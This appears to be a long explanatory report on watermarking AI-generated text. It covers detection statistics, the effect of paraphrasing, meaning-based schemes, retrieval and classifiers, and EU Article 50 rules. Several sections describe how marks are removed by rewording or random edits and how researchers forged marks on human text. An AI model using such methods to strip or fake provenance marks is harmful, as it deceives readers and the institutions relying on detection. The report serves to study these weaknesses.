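Translation is the clearest case in which a watermark fails to show who produced a text's content. If a historian writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English text carries the full watermark, as Anthropic confirms, even though the evidence and the argument are hers. If Claude writes the essay in English and another program translates it into Polish, the watermark may disappear, since Anthropic lists translation among the things that can erase it.

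If the historian only has Claude proofread the essay, Anthropic says the corrections "might be too few to register". EU law doesn't require a mark for such standard editing, and The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) notes that the watermark is also weakest here. But UNU notes that Claude generates the text afresh when someone asks it to restructure or clean up the prose, so the result can carry the mark even if every idea is human.

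A person's draft that Claude heavily edited can therefore test positive, just like one that Claude wrote. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's textGrain report, told 樊 that current watermarks share this limit because they don't account for how important an idea is. If Claude writes the draft and a person heavily edits it, the detector may find nothing.

Anthropic says its key gives only the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text. It doesn't discuss human articles that quote a chatbot, but a two-sentence quotation would probably be too short to detect. A long transcript could trigger a positive result for the whole article, even if the journalist put all of Claude's words in quotation marks. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* adds that the mark can't reliably show which sentence came from AI.

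For a rough calculation, suppose each text has 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, and Claude had an even choice between two words at half of the tokens it chose. Under Aaronson's scheme, the forerunner of Claude's, each even choice adds an average of 0.5 points to the score. Chance variation in the score is about 32 points, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags texts that score at least about 75 points above the average for unmarked text.

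| Text of 1,000 tokens | Tokens Claude chose | Average addition to the score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by Claude | 1,000 | 250 | Positive |
| Proofread essay | 20 | 5 | Negative |
| Human draft, half of it reworded by Claude | 500 | 125 | Positive |
| Article quoting a two-sentence reply | 40 | 10 | Negative |
| Article that is half chatbot transcript | 500 | 125 | Positive |

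The reworded draft and the half-transcript get the same score, although Claude did quite different work in each. On these assumptions, the detector flags the text more than half the time only once Claude has chosen about 300 of the 1,000 tokens. Gruber therefore seems to overstate the risk in warning that nobody can now proofread with Claude without risking a flag on the whole piece.

The risk applies to translation and rewriting, which people writing in a second language often need most. A philosopher's essay in Monash Lens, *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, compares a researcher who has Claude put hard-won ideas into fluent English with someone who generates a list of stale productivity tips, though both texts carry the same kind of mark.

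### What a missing mark shows

A detector may find no watermark in AI-generated text because the passage is too short, the user reworded it, or the model that wrote it doesn't add one. Etzioni names xAI's Grok and open-weight models as easy ways to get unmarked text, and concludes that the absence of a mark "proves nothing".

A negative result does not prove that a person wrote the text, but it can still be useful evidence about a narrow question. If a college wants to know whether a student pasted in an unchanged 2,000-word essay from a marked Claude model, a negative result makes that unlikely. The college would still know very little about whether the student used some other model.

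People may still take a negative watermark test as proof that a human wrote the text. The Monash Lens essay describes someone who has Claude write a whole piece, swaps in a few synonyms and passes the test. If institutions treat the watermark as the authoritative test for AI use, that person will escape suspicion more easily than today.

### Who ends up carrying the mark

Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a small unmarked model on the user's own computer can paraphrase a watermark away. Etzioni thinks removal is harder, because a paraphrase usually keeps enough of the original wording for a detector to find the watermark in a long text. But someone planning to deceive can use an unmarked model from the start.

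The software developer James Padolsey, quoted on Daring Fireball, concludes that Anthropic's approach "risks concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users". In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) likewise expects ordinary people to accept automatic labels and unscrupulous people to evade them, as happened when governments required labels on spam.

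Yet Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow, also points out that most people don't use removal tools, so the watermark will probably go on working in ordinary consumer and commercial use. Li likewise thinks textGrain is mainly useful for catching people who copy and paste AI text without changing it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* set a similar goal of making evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content is identifiable, while accepting that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

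Weak evidence about single texts can also add up to strong evidence about a large group of them. Suppose a platform tests 1,000 long reviews that praise one seller, using a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If none of the reviews were produced with a marked model, the platform should expect about ten flags. If it gets 40, somebody is almost certainly using a marked model to produce reviews, even though about a quarter of the flagged reviews would be false alarms. The platform could then investigate the seller without accusing any particular reviewer.

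Marks can also be used to filter training data, which doesn't involve accusing anyone. Developer Donn Felker, quoted in The Next Web, argues that marks help AI companies avoid training models on their own output. A filter that misses some marked text or discards some human text can still improve the training data overall.

### Accusations against innocent people

In an OpenAI survey that Willison (2024) cites, 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations. These can result from a detector's statistical error or from someone misreading a correct detection. UNU points out that professors, hiring managers and courts don't read Anthropic's help page before they act on a result.

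Marks also last as long as the text does. In Etzioni's example, a student hands in a marked essay in her first year of college, and two years later someone gets a tool that can read the mark. By then the college's rules on AI may have changed, and she may not remember which sentences she asked Claude to rework.

She may also be unable to check the result. Anthropic gives detector access to educational organisations, but individual students aren't among the groups it lists. The investor Bill Gurley warned that if only Anthropic can read the mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". But with wider access, a cheat could keep rewording a text until the detector found nothing. In mid-August 2026, as colleges prepared for the new academic year, Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate.

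Someone could also plant a mark on another person's work. UNU cites 2024 research in which a team at ETH Zurich queried watermarked models until it could imitate their patterns. The team then tried to put false marks on human-written text and succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. The attack predates Claude's watermark, so it doesn't show that Claude's mark is equally easy to forge.

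Leaving text unmarked wouldn't end the accusations, though, because teachers and editors would still have classifiers and their own impressions of style. Meyer's *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers* describes a 2023 Stanford study in which seven classifiers between them flagged more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite those essays in more sophisticated language, the classifiers judged them to be human-written. A watermark detector doesn't penalise a limited vocabulary in this way. Even Goedecke points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark.

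A college with a watermark detector would probably also keep its classifier, since the watermark covers only some companies' models. The danger of false accusations is therefore a stronger argument for rules about evidence than for unmarked text. 樊 advises schools and media organisations to treat a detection only as a reason to begin a human review. Rijo reports that OpenAI has kept its text detector off the public web because of what it calls "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Edwards compares a watermark to a car's registration, which is legally useful because it identifies the registered keeper, even though the keeper may not have been driving when an accident happened.

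### Certifying authentic work

With certification, people who want readers to trust their work supply evidence of its origin, and nobody has to mark anything else. This works best for photographs. Some manufacturers' cameras can sign a picture as they take it, using the signed-metadata standard C2PA. The signature ties the file to a device that recorded light from something in front of it.

A forger can still photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen and get a genuine signature, but has to hide reflections, the screen's flatness and its pixel pattern, and make sure the recorded time fits the story. The system also depends on the security of the device, and Edwards mentions that someone had already hacked C2PA on high-end phones.

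A word processor can record much less than a camera about how a work was made. A photograph forms inside the camera, but a writer can compose a sentence anywhere before typing it. Someone can generate an essay on a phone and retype it on a laptop, and the file will contain the same characters as if that person had composed it. Retyping leaves no reflection or pixel pattern to reveal the copying. Goedecke suggests that readers could in theory trust a file whose signed metadata records that a human created it, but for prose, the signing software can confirm only that someone typed the words.

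Recording the writing process makes this kind of cheating take more work. A text editor can save every keystroke, pause and deletion, and a person who copies a finished essay may type it from beginning to end at a suspiciously steady pace. But a patient cheat can add false starts, and a program can generate a plausible edit history. Honest writers also have to show their private notes and abandoned drafts to whoever checks the record.

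Supervising or questioning the writer gives better evidence. A student can write in an exam room without a phone, or answer questions about an essay afterwards. A newspaper could question a writer about an important article, but an online forum can't do this for every post.

Certification of books may rest on trust. AI Apps for Authors, a website for writers, complains that a "Human Authored" badge depends on a signed promise. A publisher can hold a dishonest author to that promise, but readers can't verify it.

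A publisher's signature certifies who stands behind a text, which is easier to establish than human authorship. If a newspaper signs its articles, readers can tell a genuine article from a forgery that uses the newspaper's name, though the signature doesn't show how much of the article a model wrote. In *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, one contributor proposes a verifiable chain that shows who stood behind the publishing, signing or distribution of AI-assisted content.

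The publisher could answer that question in a note. Policy Circle's *AI watermarks erase human authors twice, while claiming to protect authenticity* calls for a "more honest, graded account" of human involvement. The historian could state that she wrote the essay in Polish and Claude translated it. Readers would learn far more from that than from a positive watermark test. But a dishonest author could say the same about an essay that Claude wrote from scratch.

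If certification became common, it could also cast suspicion on honest people, which is something the critics themselves complain about. Goedecke expects readers to be wary of files without a record, which would include pictures from older cameras. Edwards worries that automated moderation could treat the presence or absence of provenance data as a sign that content is deceptive or even untrue. For prose, that would put pressure on anyone who writes in a plain text editor or refuses to let software record their drafts. Certification is easier to justify for a prize entry or a sworn statement, where the writer has a specific reason to prove how the text was produced.

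## How well text can be detected after paraphrase

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector finds the textGrain watermark in about 80% of unedited 200-token psychology passages. Rewording lowers detection sharply. In a test on 400-token texts that 樊 describes, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. All these detection rates are for a target false-positive rate of 1%.

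A 400-token text has about 300 words, so the lowest figure corresponds to about 75 changed words, with every sentence still in its original place. A 200-token text would probably be harder to detect because it contains less evidence. That matters because the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content uses 200 tokens as a threshold.

### Why scattered edits do so much damage

A text watermark ties each token to the key and to a few tokens before it. If someone changes a token, the detector loses that token's contribution and also computes the wrong pattern for the next few, because their context has changed. If the scheme uses four preceding tokens, a token still counts only when it and all four of its predecessors are unchanged. When 10% of the tokens are changed at random, 59% (0.9⁵) still count, and when 25% are changed, 24% (0.75⁵) do.

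In the earlier green-list example, a marked 200-token text had 100 green tokens, 50 more than expected by chance, which gave a z-score of 8.2. If only a quarter of that surplus remains after paraphrasing, the text has 12.5 extra green tokens and z falls to about 2.0. This is below the 2.33 required for a 1% false-positive rate, so the detector would miss the typical text. An 800-token text edited in the same way would keep 50 extra green tokens. The standard deviation of the chance count only doubles, from 6.1 to 12.2, so z would be about 4.1.

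The table extends this example. It assumes that scores for marked texts vary as much as scores for unmarked ones.

| Length | Surplus green tokens left | Average z | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Detected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 12.5 | 2.0 | 39% | 1% |
| 400 tokens | 25 | 2.9 | 71% | 8% |
| 800 tokens | 50 | 4.1 | 96% | 43% |
| 1,600 tokens | 100 | 5.8 | Nearly 100% | 93% |

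This largely explains why early results looked better than OpenAI's figures. In their 2023 follow-up on reliability, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly reword marked texts. The detector could still find the mark, but it needed 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. In the example above, the average z reaches the threshold for that rate at about 870 tokens. A mark can therefore remain detectable in a long article after paraphrase but be nearly useless in a single reworded paragraph.

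The choice of measure also made the early results look better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported that the area under the curve stayed above 0.85 for 200-token texts reworded by GPT-3.5 or by specialised paraphrasing models. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random guessing would give 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, 0.85 corresponds to detecting only about 20% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

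The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of textGrain's signal survives. Detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% correspond to average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Replacing a quarter of the words therefore left more than a third of the signal, but most texts fell below the detection threshold. With that much editing, a text would need about 2,800 tokens, or 2,100 words, for 90% detection. The real figure is probably higher, because the method overestimated the benefit of longer texts when applied to OpenAI's results. From 80% detection at 200 tokens, it predicts 98% at 400 tokens, but OpenAI measured about 95%. Texts differ in how much choice of words they offer, and longer samples don't fully make up for that.

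Edits that leave whole paragraphs intact weaken detection much less. If someone completely rewrites half of the 800-token text and leaves the other half unchanged, 100 surplus green tokens remain, and z is still about 8.2.

Better schemes can start with a stronger signal. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detecting 91–95% of unedited 256-token outputs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. In Mistral's comparison, its method beat textGrain and SynthID-Text while reducing variety by a similar amount. But Mistral's method also computes its random numbers from the preceding tokens, so changing those tokens disrupts it. If rewording weakened its signal by the same proportion as textGrain's, the detector would catch only about a quarter of the 256-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

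### Tying the mark to meaning

Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain report, told 樊 that future watermarks could be embedded in a text's meaning instead of in single tokens. A paraphrase changes the words but should keep the meaning, so such a watermark should be more likely to survive. Researchers published several methods of this kind in 2026.

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the tokens in a model's vocabulary into four clusters by meaning. At each step, a key and the clusters of the previous three tokens determine which cluster the next token should come from. The model then picks a token from that cluster using its own probabilities. Averaged over all keys, each token's probability stays the same. If someone changes "overcast" to "grey", the new word probably belongs to the same cluster, so it still counts as a match and doesn't change which clusters are expected for the following words.

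Ai and He tested detection after paraphrase on news-style passages of 200 to 300 tokens from Llama-2-13B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their detector caught every unedited passage. It caught 54–59% after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, reworded the whole text, depending on how much DIPPER also rearranged it. The green-list detection rate fell from nearly 100% to between 31% and 48%. At the strongest setting, the green-list detector found only 31% of the texts, although its area under the curve was still 0.83.

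SynthID-Text did worst in the comparison, with detection falling from 94% to 2% at that setting. The result depended heavily on the paraphraser, though. When OPT-2.7B, a small general-purpose model, paraphrased the text, detection was 44% for SynthID-Text and 91% for PASA. Google and Anthropic both use SynthID-Text or a version of it, so paraphrasing may also make text from Gemini and Claude harder to detect. These figures can't be applied directly to either product, because the companies' models, settings and detectors differ from those in the experiment.

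### Marking whole sentences

Other methods mark whole sentences. In older versions, the rule for each sentence depended on the sentence before it, which made detection less reliable when a paraphraser split or merged sentences. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a baseball report, in which GPT-3.5 split one sentence about three players' runs into two. The detector then checks each new sentence separately for a mark, and it applies a different rule to the following sentence, because the text before it has changed. SemStamp, one of these older methods, fell from 91% detection to 22% on book summaries after GPT-3.5 reworded them, even at a looser false-positive rate of 5%.

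AliMark instead writes a fixed secret sequence of bits (zeros and ones) into the text, eight per sentence. The model drafts 64 versions of its next sentence. A second program converts the meaning of each version into eight bits, and the model keeps a version whose bits best match the next part of the secret sequence. If the versions' bits were random and independent, at least one version would match all eight about 22% of the time and at least seven about 90% of the time.

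The detector extracts the bits from each sentence of a text and lines them up with the secret sequence, allowing for missing and extra sentences. It also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in the middle, in case the paraphraser split or merged sentences.

The researchers tested AliMark on 12-sentence texts from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table compares the results with PASA's, all at a 1% false-positive rate.

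| Test | Kind of rewriting | Meaning-based mark | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA, 200–300 tokens | Whole text, by DIPPER | 54–59% | 31–48% | 2% (strongest setting only) |
| AliMark, 12 sentences | One sentence at a time | 70–95% | 0–1% | 0–44% |
| AliMark, 12 sentences | Whole text, by DIPPER or GPT-3.5 | 29–60% | Under 1% | 0–6% |

The two sets of results disagree about the green list. After rewriting by DIPPER, up to 48% of its watermarked text is still detected in one experiment and under 1% in the other. Ai and He used a larger model and sampled with more randomness, which gives a watermark more room to influence word choice. But in the AliMark tests, detection of the green list was about as good as chance even after the OPT model had mildly reworded single sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results and suggests that the green list was tested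 with unsuitable settings, so AliMark's lead over it is probably exaggerated. AliMark's lead over other sentence-based methods is more convincing for whole-text rewriting. On news text reworded one sentence at a time, an older method called PMark did better.

AliMark's robustness takes a lot of computation because the model drafts dozens of sentences for each one it keeps. With eight drafts per sentence instead of 64, detection of book summaries reworded by DIPPER fell from 62% to 25%, at a 5% false-positive rate. A chat application would also have to wait for a complete sentence before showing any of it.

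### A secret direction

*SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Picture each sentence's embedding as an arrow, and the key as setting a secret direction. For every new sentence, the model drafts 64 candidates and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the arrows so far closest to that direction. The detector adds up the arrows, scales the total to a standard length and measures how closely it aligns with the secret direction. Reordering intact sentences has no effect, because a sum doesn't depend on order.

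In tests on continuations of news articles by three small models, the method averaged 88–90% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The best competing method averaged 78–82%, depending on the model. These averages cover unedited text and four kinds of paraphrase. If all five conditions count equally, the average for paraphrased text must be at least 85%, since detection of unedited text can't exceed 100%. But detection after the most damaging kind of paraphrase could be as low as 41% and still fit the overall average.

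False positives could fall mostly on people who write about certain subjects, even if the overall error rate is still 1%. Gumma and colleagues prove that an unmarked text's score follows a standard bell curve if the key is random. In practice a provider would keep one key for a long time, and texts with similar meanings get similar scores under the same key. If two human essays on the same topic have embeddings with a correlation of 0.9, and one exceeds the 1% threshold by chance, the other will also exceed it more than half the time. A school that sets one essay question could then see a whole group of students falsely flagged. The provider could reduce this risk by rotating keys, but each extra key the detector tries increases the chance that an unmarked text will match one.

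### How far to trust the figures

In these tests, meaning-based marks survive paraphrase better than token-based ones. But the inventors of the meaning-based marks ran all the comparisons, mostly on base models, which only continue a text. When Ai and He marked the chat version of Llama-2-13B, detection of unedited text fell from 100% to about 88%. They suggest that chat training makes the model's writing more constrained. Since the public mostly uses chat models, detection of paraphrased text from those models may well be lower than in these tests.

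Detection also depends on subject matter. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tested eight watermarks on seven tasks with three levels of entropy, and found that current methods struggle to perform consistently across the levels. A detection rate measured on news or psychology texts is therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on reworded legal clauses or computer documentation.

Te Lintelo and colleagues' secret-experts mark, which is built into the weights of open-weight models, survives paraphrase about as well as some of the marks above and better than most of the token-based ones. On 300-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from around 90% to 34.9% in one paraphrase test and 57.0% in another.

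### Searching the provider's records

Searching a provider's logs for a text with the same meaning can work even when a paraphrase has changed nearly all the words.

Krishna and colleagues tested retrieval in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), the paper that introduced DIPPER. They stored 15 million model outputs, reworded some of them with DIPPER and searched the stored outputs for matches. Across different settings, the search detected 80–97% of the reworded texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, a much higher share than any token-based watermark achieved in the DIPPER tests above.

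A large provider would have a harder task, because every stored answer is another chance for a false match. At a million answers a day, it would pass 15 million in about two weeks. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with that many answers, the chance that an unrelated text matches any particular one must be below about one in 1.5 billion. With a billion answers, it must be below one in 100 billion. The provider would have to require closer matches as its records grew, so it would miss more heavily reworded texts.

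Krishna and colleagues found only a slight loss of accuracy as their collection grew to 15 million texts. Popular questions are probably a bigger problem than the size of the collection. Thousands of people ask a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, and a pupil who explains it correctly without help will write something close to many of the stored answers. Log searches work better for unusual texts, such as a personal essay or a fake review with invented details, because a match in meaning is then unlikely to be a coincidence.

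### Classifiers on reworded text

Li Xiang also suggested combining a watermark with a classifier that detects the general statistical features of AI writing. If a student has Claude write an essay and another model reword it, Claude's watermark may be gone, but the text is still AI-written, so a classifier may still detect it.

DetectGPT, an early detector, tests how probable a text is according to a language model. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the paraphrasing model DIPPER reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

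Later commercial tools did much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial classifiers and an open-source one. Pangram, one of the commercial tools, had false positive and false negative rates near zero. It remained accurate on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text processed by "humanizer" tools, which reword AI writing to make it look human. It was the only tool that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

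This makes the best classifiers stronger than today's watermarks on text that a machine has reworded. But Puccetti warns that classifiers do worse in real use than on curated test sets, and companies have released many new models since 2025. A classifier also can't identify the provider as a watermark can, and its evidence is harder to check. Someone accused on the basis of a classifier's result can only dispute a judgement about style. If a person rewrites an AI draft by hand, each rewritten sentence makes the style more human, so the classifier's evidence gradually disappears too.

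### What no watermark can guarantee

Better engineering may raise all these numbers, but a mathematical result limits how far. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without seriously damaging the quality of the content. It proves that no such watermark can exist under two assumptions. First, the person trying to erase it can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the request. Second, they can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of these can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

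The argument is that a detector must rarely flag unmarked text, so most of the possible good answers to a request must count as unmarked. Someone who keeps moving at random from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one eventually. They don't need to have the key or know which watermarking scheme the provider uses. The proof also covers images.

The second assumption may not hold for requests with few good answers, but those leave little room for a text watermark anyway. A better objection is that the theorem doesn't establish how much work it takes to erase a mark in practice. A long series of changes, each with a quality check, may take more work than writing the text by hand. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model weaker than the one that wrote the text can erase the mark, and that this will become easier as models improve. The result is strong evidence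 against relying on watermarks to stop determined people, but it doesn't show how many ordinary users will leave the mark intact.

Ai and He prove a related limit for marks that must survive every rewording with the same meaning. If the mark may not change the model's probabilities, the lowest possible miss rate is

Σ max(Pₖ − α, 0),

where Pₖ is the probability that the model's answer has meaning k, α is the permitted false-positive rate, and the sum runs over all possible meanings.

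For example, suppose a question has ten equally likely answers that differ in meaning, and the permitted false-positive rate is 1%. Each answer has a probability of 10%, so each adds 9 percentage points to the minimum miss rate, for a total of 90%. With 50 equally likely meanings, the minimum is 50%, and with 100 it is 0%.

A detector that flags a model's answer however it is reworded will also flag a person who gives the same answer independently. To keep false positives to 1%, it can flag any one meaning for at most 1% of random keys. If a question has only ten possible answers that differ in meaning, there is at most a 10% chance that the model has a flagged one to choose. A short story could carry a very robust mark because it has a great many possible meanings, but an explanation of why the sky is blue has too few.

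### Why robust marks are easier to forge

A watermark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. Suppose Claude writes a 300-word summary of a drug trial and concludes that the drug is safe. Someone inserts "not" before "safe" and publishes the summary as Claude's work. A detector that can find the watermark after 75 words have changed will also find it after one word is added, whereas a cryptographic signature would no longer verify.

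Forgers may also learn a watermark's pattern well enough to put it on text the provider never produced. The main protection is a pattern that changes with the context and seldom repeats. A longer context makes the pattern repeat less often, but it also breaks more easily. Ai and He cite work by Shen and colleagues that identifies this trade-off. With four clusters, PASA has 4³, or 64, different contexts when the context is three tokens long. With eight tokens it has 65,536, which should make the pattern much harder to learn. But in Ai and He's experiment, when a model could replace up to half of the tokens, detection was 72% with the three-token context and 15% with the eight-token one, at a 1% false-positive rate.

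An ETH Zurich team that forged watermarks also removed them from about 85% of the texts it tried, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). Soheil Feizi, a University of Maryland researcher who wasn't involved, said the work showed the need for caution before using such detectors on a large scale. Nikola Jovanović, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI-generated content.

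Restricting access to the detector makes both attacks harder. Li Xiang told 樊 that OpenAI should limit who can use the textGrain detector and how often, even if it widens access.

### What a hit or a miss is worth

A flagged text is less likely to be marked when marked texts are rare, and paraphrasing lowers the likelihood further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are marked and the detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 marked texts and nine of the 900 unmarked ones, so about 90% of the texts it flags are marked. If paraphrasing lowers the true-positive rate to 17%, the detector flags 17 marked texts and the same nine unmarked ones, so about 65% of the texts it flags are marked.

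Paraphrasing reduces the value of a negative result faster than that of a positive one. If a text has a 10% chance of being marked before the test, a negative result lowers that chance to 2.2% when the detector's true-positive rate is 80%. When the rate is 17%, the chance falls only to 8.5%, so a negative result on paraphrased text is almost worthless.

| True-positive rate | Hits that are right if 10% of texts are marked | Chance that an unflagged text is marked, if 10% are | Hits that are right if 1% of texts are marked |
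|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 2.2% | 45% |
| 17% | 65% | 8.5% | 15% |

For other shares of marked text, odds are easier to work with. If the detector flags a text, the odds that the text is marked rise by a factor of 80 in the first row and 17 in the second. This factor is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the detector does not flag the text, the odds are multiplied by about 0.2 in the first row and 0.84 in the second. This factor is the share of marked texts that the detector misses divided by the share of unmarked texts that it correctly passes, and a factor of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

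Brookings considers even a 1% false-positive rate unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education and spam detection. At that rate, a university that tested 20,000 essays without watermarks would expect to flag about 200 of them wrongly. It could require stronger evidence, but it would then miss most of the reworded texts it would otherwise detect. On the rough scale used earlier, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce detection of unedited 400-token textGrain passages from 92% to about 74%. With a quarter of the words replaced, detection would fall from 17% to about 4%.

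Real collections contain both edited and unedited text, and people who leave the text unedited are more likely to be caught. Suppose half of the students who submit marked 400-token answers leave them unchanged and the other half replace a quarter of the words. At textGrain's detection rates of 92% for unchanged answers and 17% for edited ones, about 84% of the correctly flagged answers would be unchanged. A university that used the flagged answers to estimate how often students disguise AI text would get about one in six, when the true figure was one in two.

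## European Union rules: layered marks and a duty on the provider

Article 50 of the 2024 AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to mark AI-generated text, even though rewording can make the mark undetectable. Marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

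Two documents from the summer of 2026 explain how companies can comply. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out measures that companies can sign up to voluntarily. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) give the Commission's reading of the law. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

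### Who has to do what

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning companies or other bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU under their own name, free or for a fee. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. They must also give people a way to detect the mark, since in the European Commission's view a mark without a detector doesn't satisfy the law.

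Article 50(4) covers deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The provider's hidden mark can't replace this label, because people would need a tool to find it.

The text rule has a wide exception. A publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects reviewers to know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it. Whether a text needs a label therefore depends more on whether anyone took responsibility for checking it than on who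 wrote it. A newspaper can publish an AI-written summary of a council decision without a label if its editor has checked it, but a website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy straight from the model must label them.

Private individuals have no labelling duty. The Commission's examples include students who use AI to write their homework and people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. The provider must still mark the output in both cases, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell viewers about the mark.

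| Who | Example | Duty under Article 50(2) or 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system | The company behind a chatbot or image app | Mark the output and make the mark detectable |
| Deployer | A newspaper or advertising agency | Label deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest |
| Developer that supplies only a model | A company that publishes model weights | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
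| Private user | Someone who posts a deepfake as a hobby | None |
| Platform that only hosts content | A social network showing its users' posts | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks |

One company can have several of these roles. A social network that builds an image generator into its app may be the provider of that generator, and it becomes a deployer when its marketing department uses AI to make an advertisement.

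### What very large platforms owe their users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further than Article 50 for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The steps listed in the law include putting "prominent markings" on realistic fake images, audio and video, and giving users an easy way to flag such content.

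This provision is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it applies to fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. But it is one item on a list of possible measures, and a platform can argue that it has reduced the risk in another way. A regulator would probably have to show that the platform's measures were inadequate as a whole, which is much harder than pointing to one unlabelled video.

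The item on markings also leaves out text. AI-written disinformation can still count as a risk that a very large platform must reduce, and the European Commission expects hidden marks to help platforms find it. But a platform would need access to the detectors for text watermarks. Neither law specifically requires it to label a post that a chatbot wrote.

### When somebody removes a mark

If a private user makes a realistic picture of a flood, deletes its signed record and posts it, it isn't clear who, if anyone, is liable. Article 50 requires providers to add marks, but it doesn't expressly forbid others from removing them.

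The Code fills part of this gap by contract. Signatories must try to preserve metadata on files that users feed into their systems, and their terms of use must prohibit deliberately removing it. They may not offer or advertise tools meant to get round machine-readable marks. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a signatory can't guarantee that others will comply and isn't responsible for those who don't.

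The required prohibition covers only metadata, so someone who has another model reword Claude's text to remove the watermark wouldn't violate it. A company could still write stricter terms.

A provider could still be liable if its mark was too weak. Under the Code, marks should withstand typical changes such as paraphrasing, swapping words, and translating a text into another language and back. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate and requires robustness only where technically feasible. OpenAI's detector misses most passages once synonyms replace a quarter of the words, and whether that complies depends on what OpenAI could reasonably have achieved. Meaning-based watermarks survive paraphrasing better, but they are mostly research prototypes, and the Commission says the state of the art doesn't necessarily include experimental research. On that reading, OpenAI's watermark probably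 complies for now.

A deployer who strips the record from a deepfake must still label it, but a platform whose software discards the record during an upload breaks no duty under Article 50. So when a private user posts a properly marked picture and the platform removes the mark, there may be no breach of the AI Act by anyone. A court could require the provider's mark to be more robust, but none has had to decide this yet.

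### Two layers for files, one for plain text

As a rule, signatories of the Code must put at least two machine-readable marks on their output, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. One mark is signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated or altered, with a time stamp where the system has a clock. The other is a watermark. The rule applies to images, audio, video and containerised text, the Code's term for text inside a PDF, Word document or web page.

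Free-form text has no container to hold a signed record, so Bontcheva and colleagues accept a watermark alone. A chatbot's answer might therefore need only a watermark as plain text, but also a signed record when the user exports it as a PDF. A single layer is also enough for AI built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, where technical barriers stop the output from leaving.

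A provider may keep logs or fingerprints as an extra, but they aren't sufficient by themselves. A provider that can identify all the text its application has generated by searching its own records would still need to watermark that text. If it keeps logs, it must limit them to the output and give users control over what it stores and for how long.

The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking and requires a mark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The law firm Freshfields reads this as an exemption for everything below 200 tokens, or about 150 words. That would exempt most product reviews, comments and social media posts, which include much of the text that people might use to deceive others online. Short passages are hard to test, and even at 200 tokens OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited passages.

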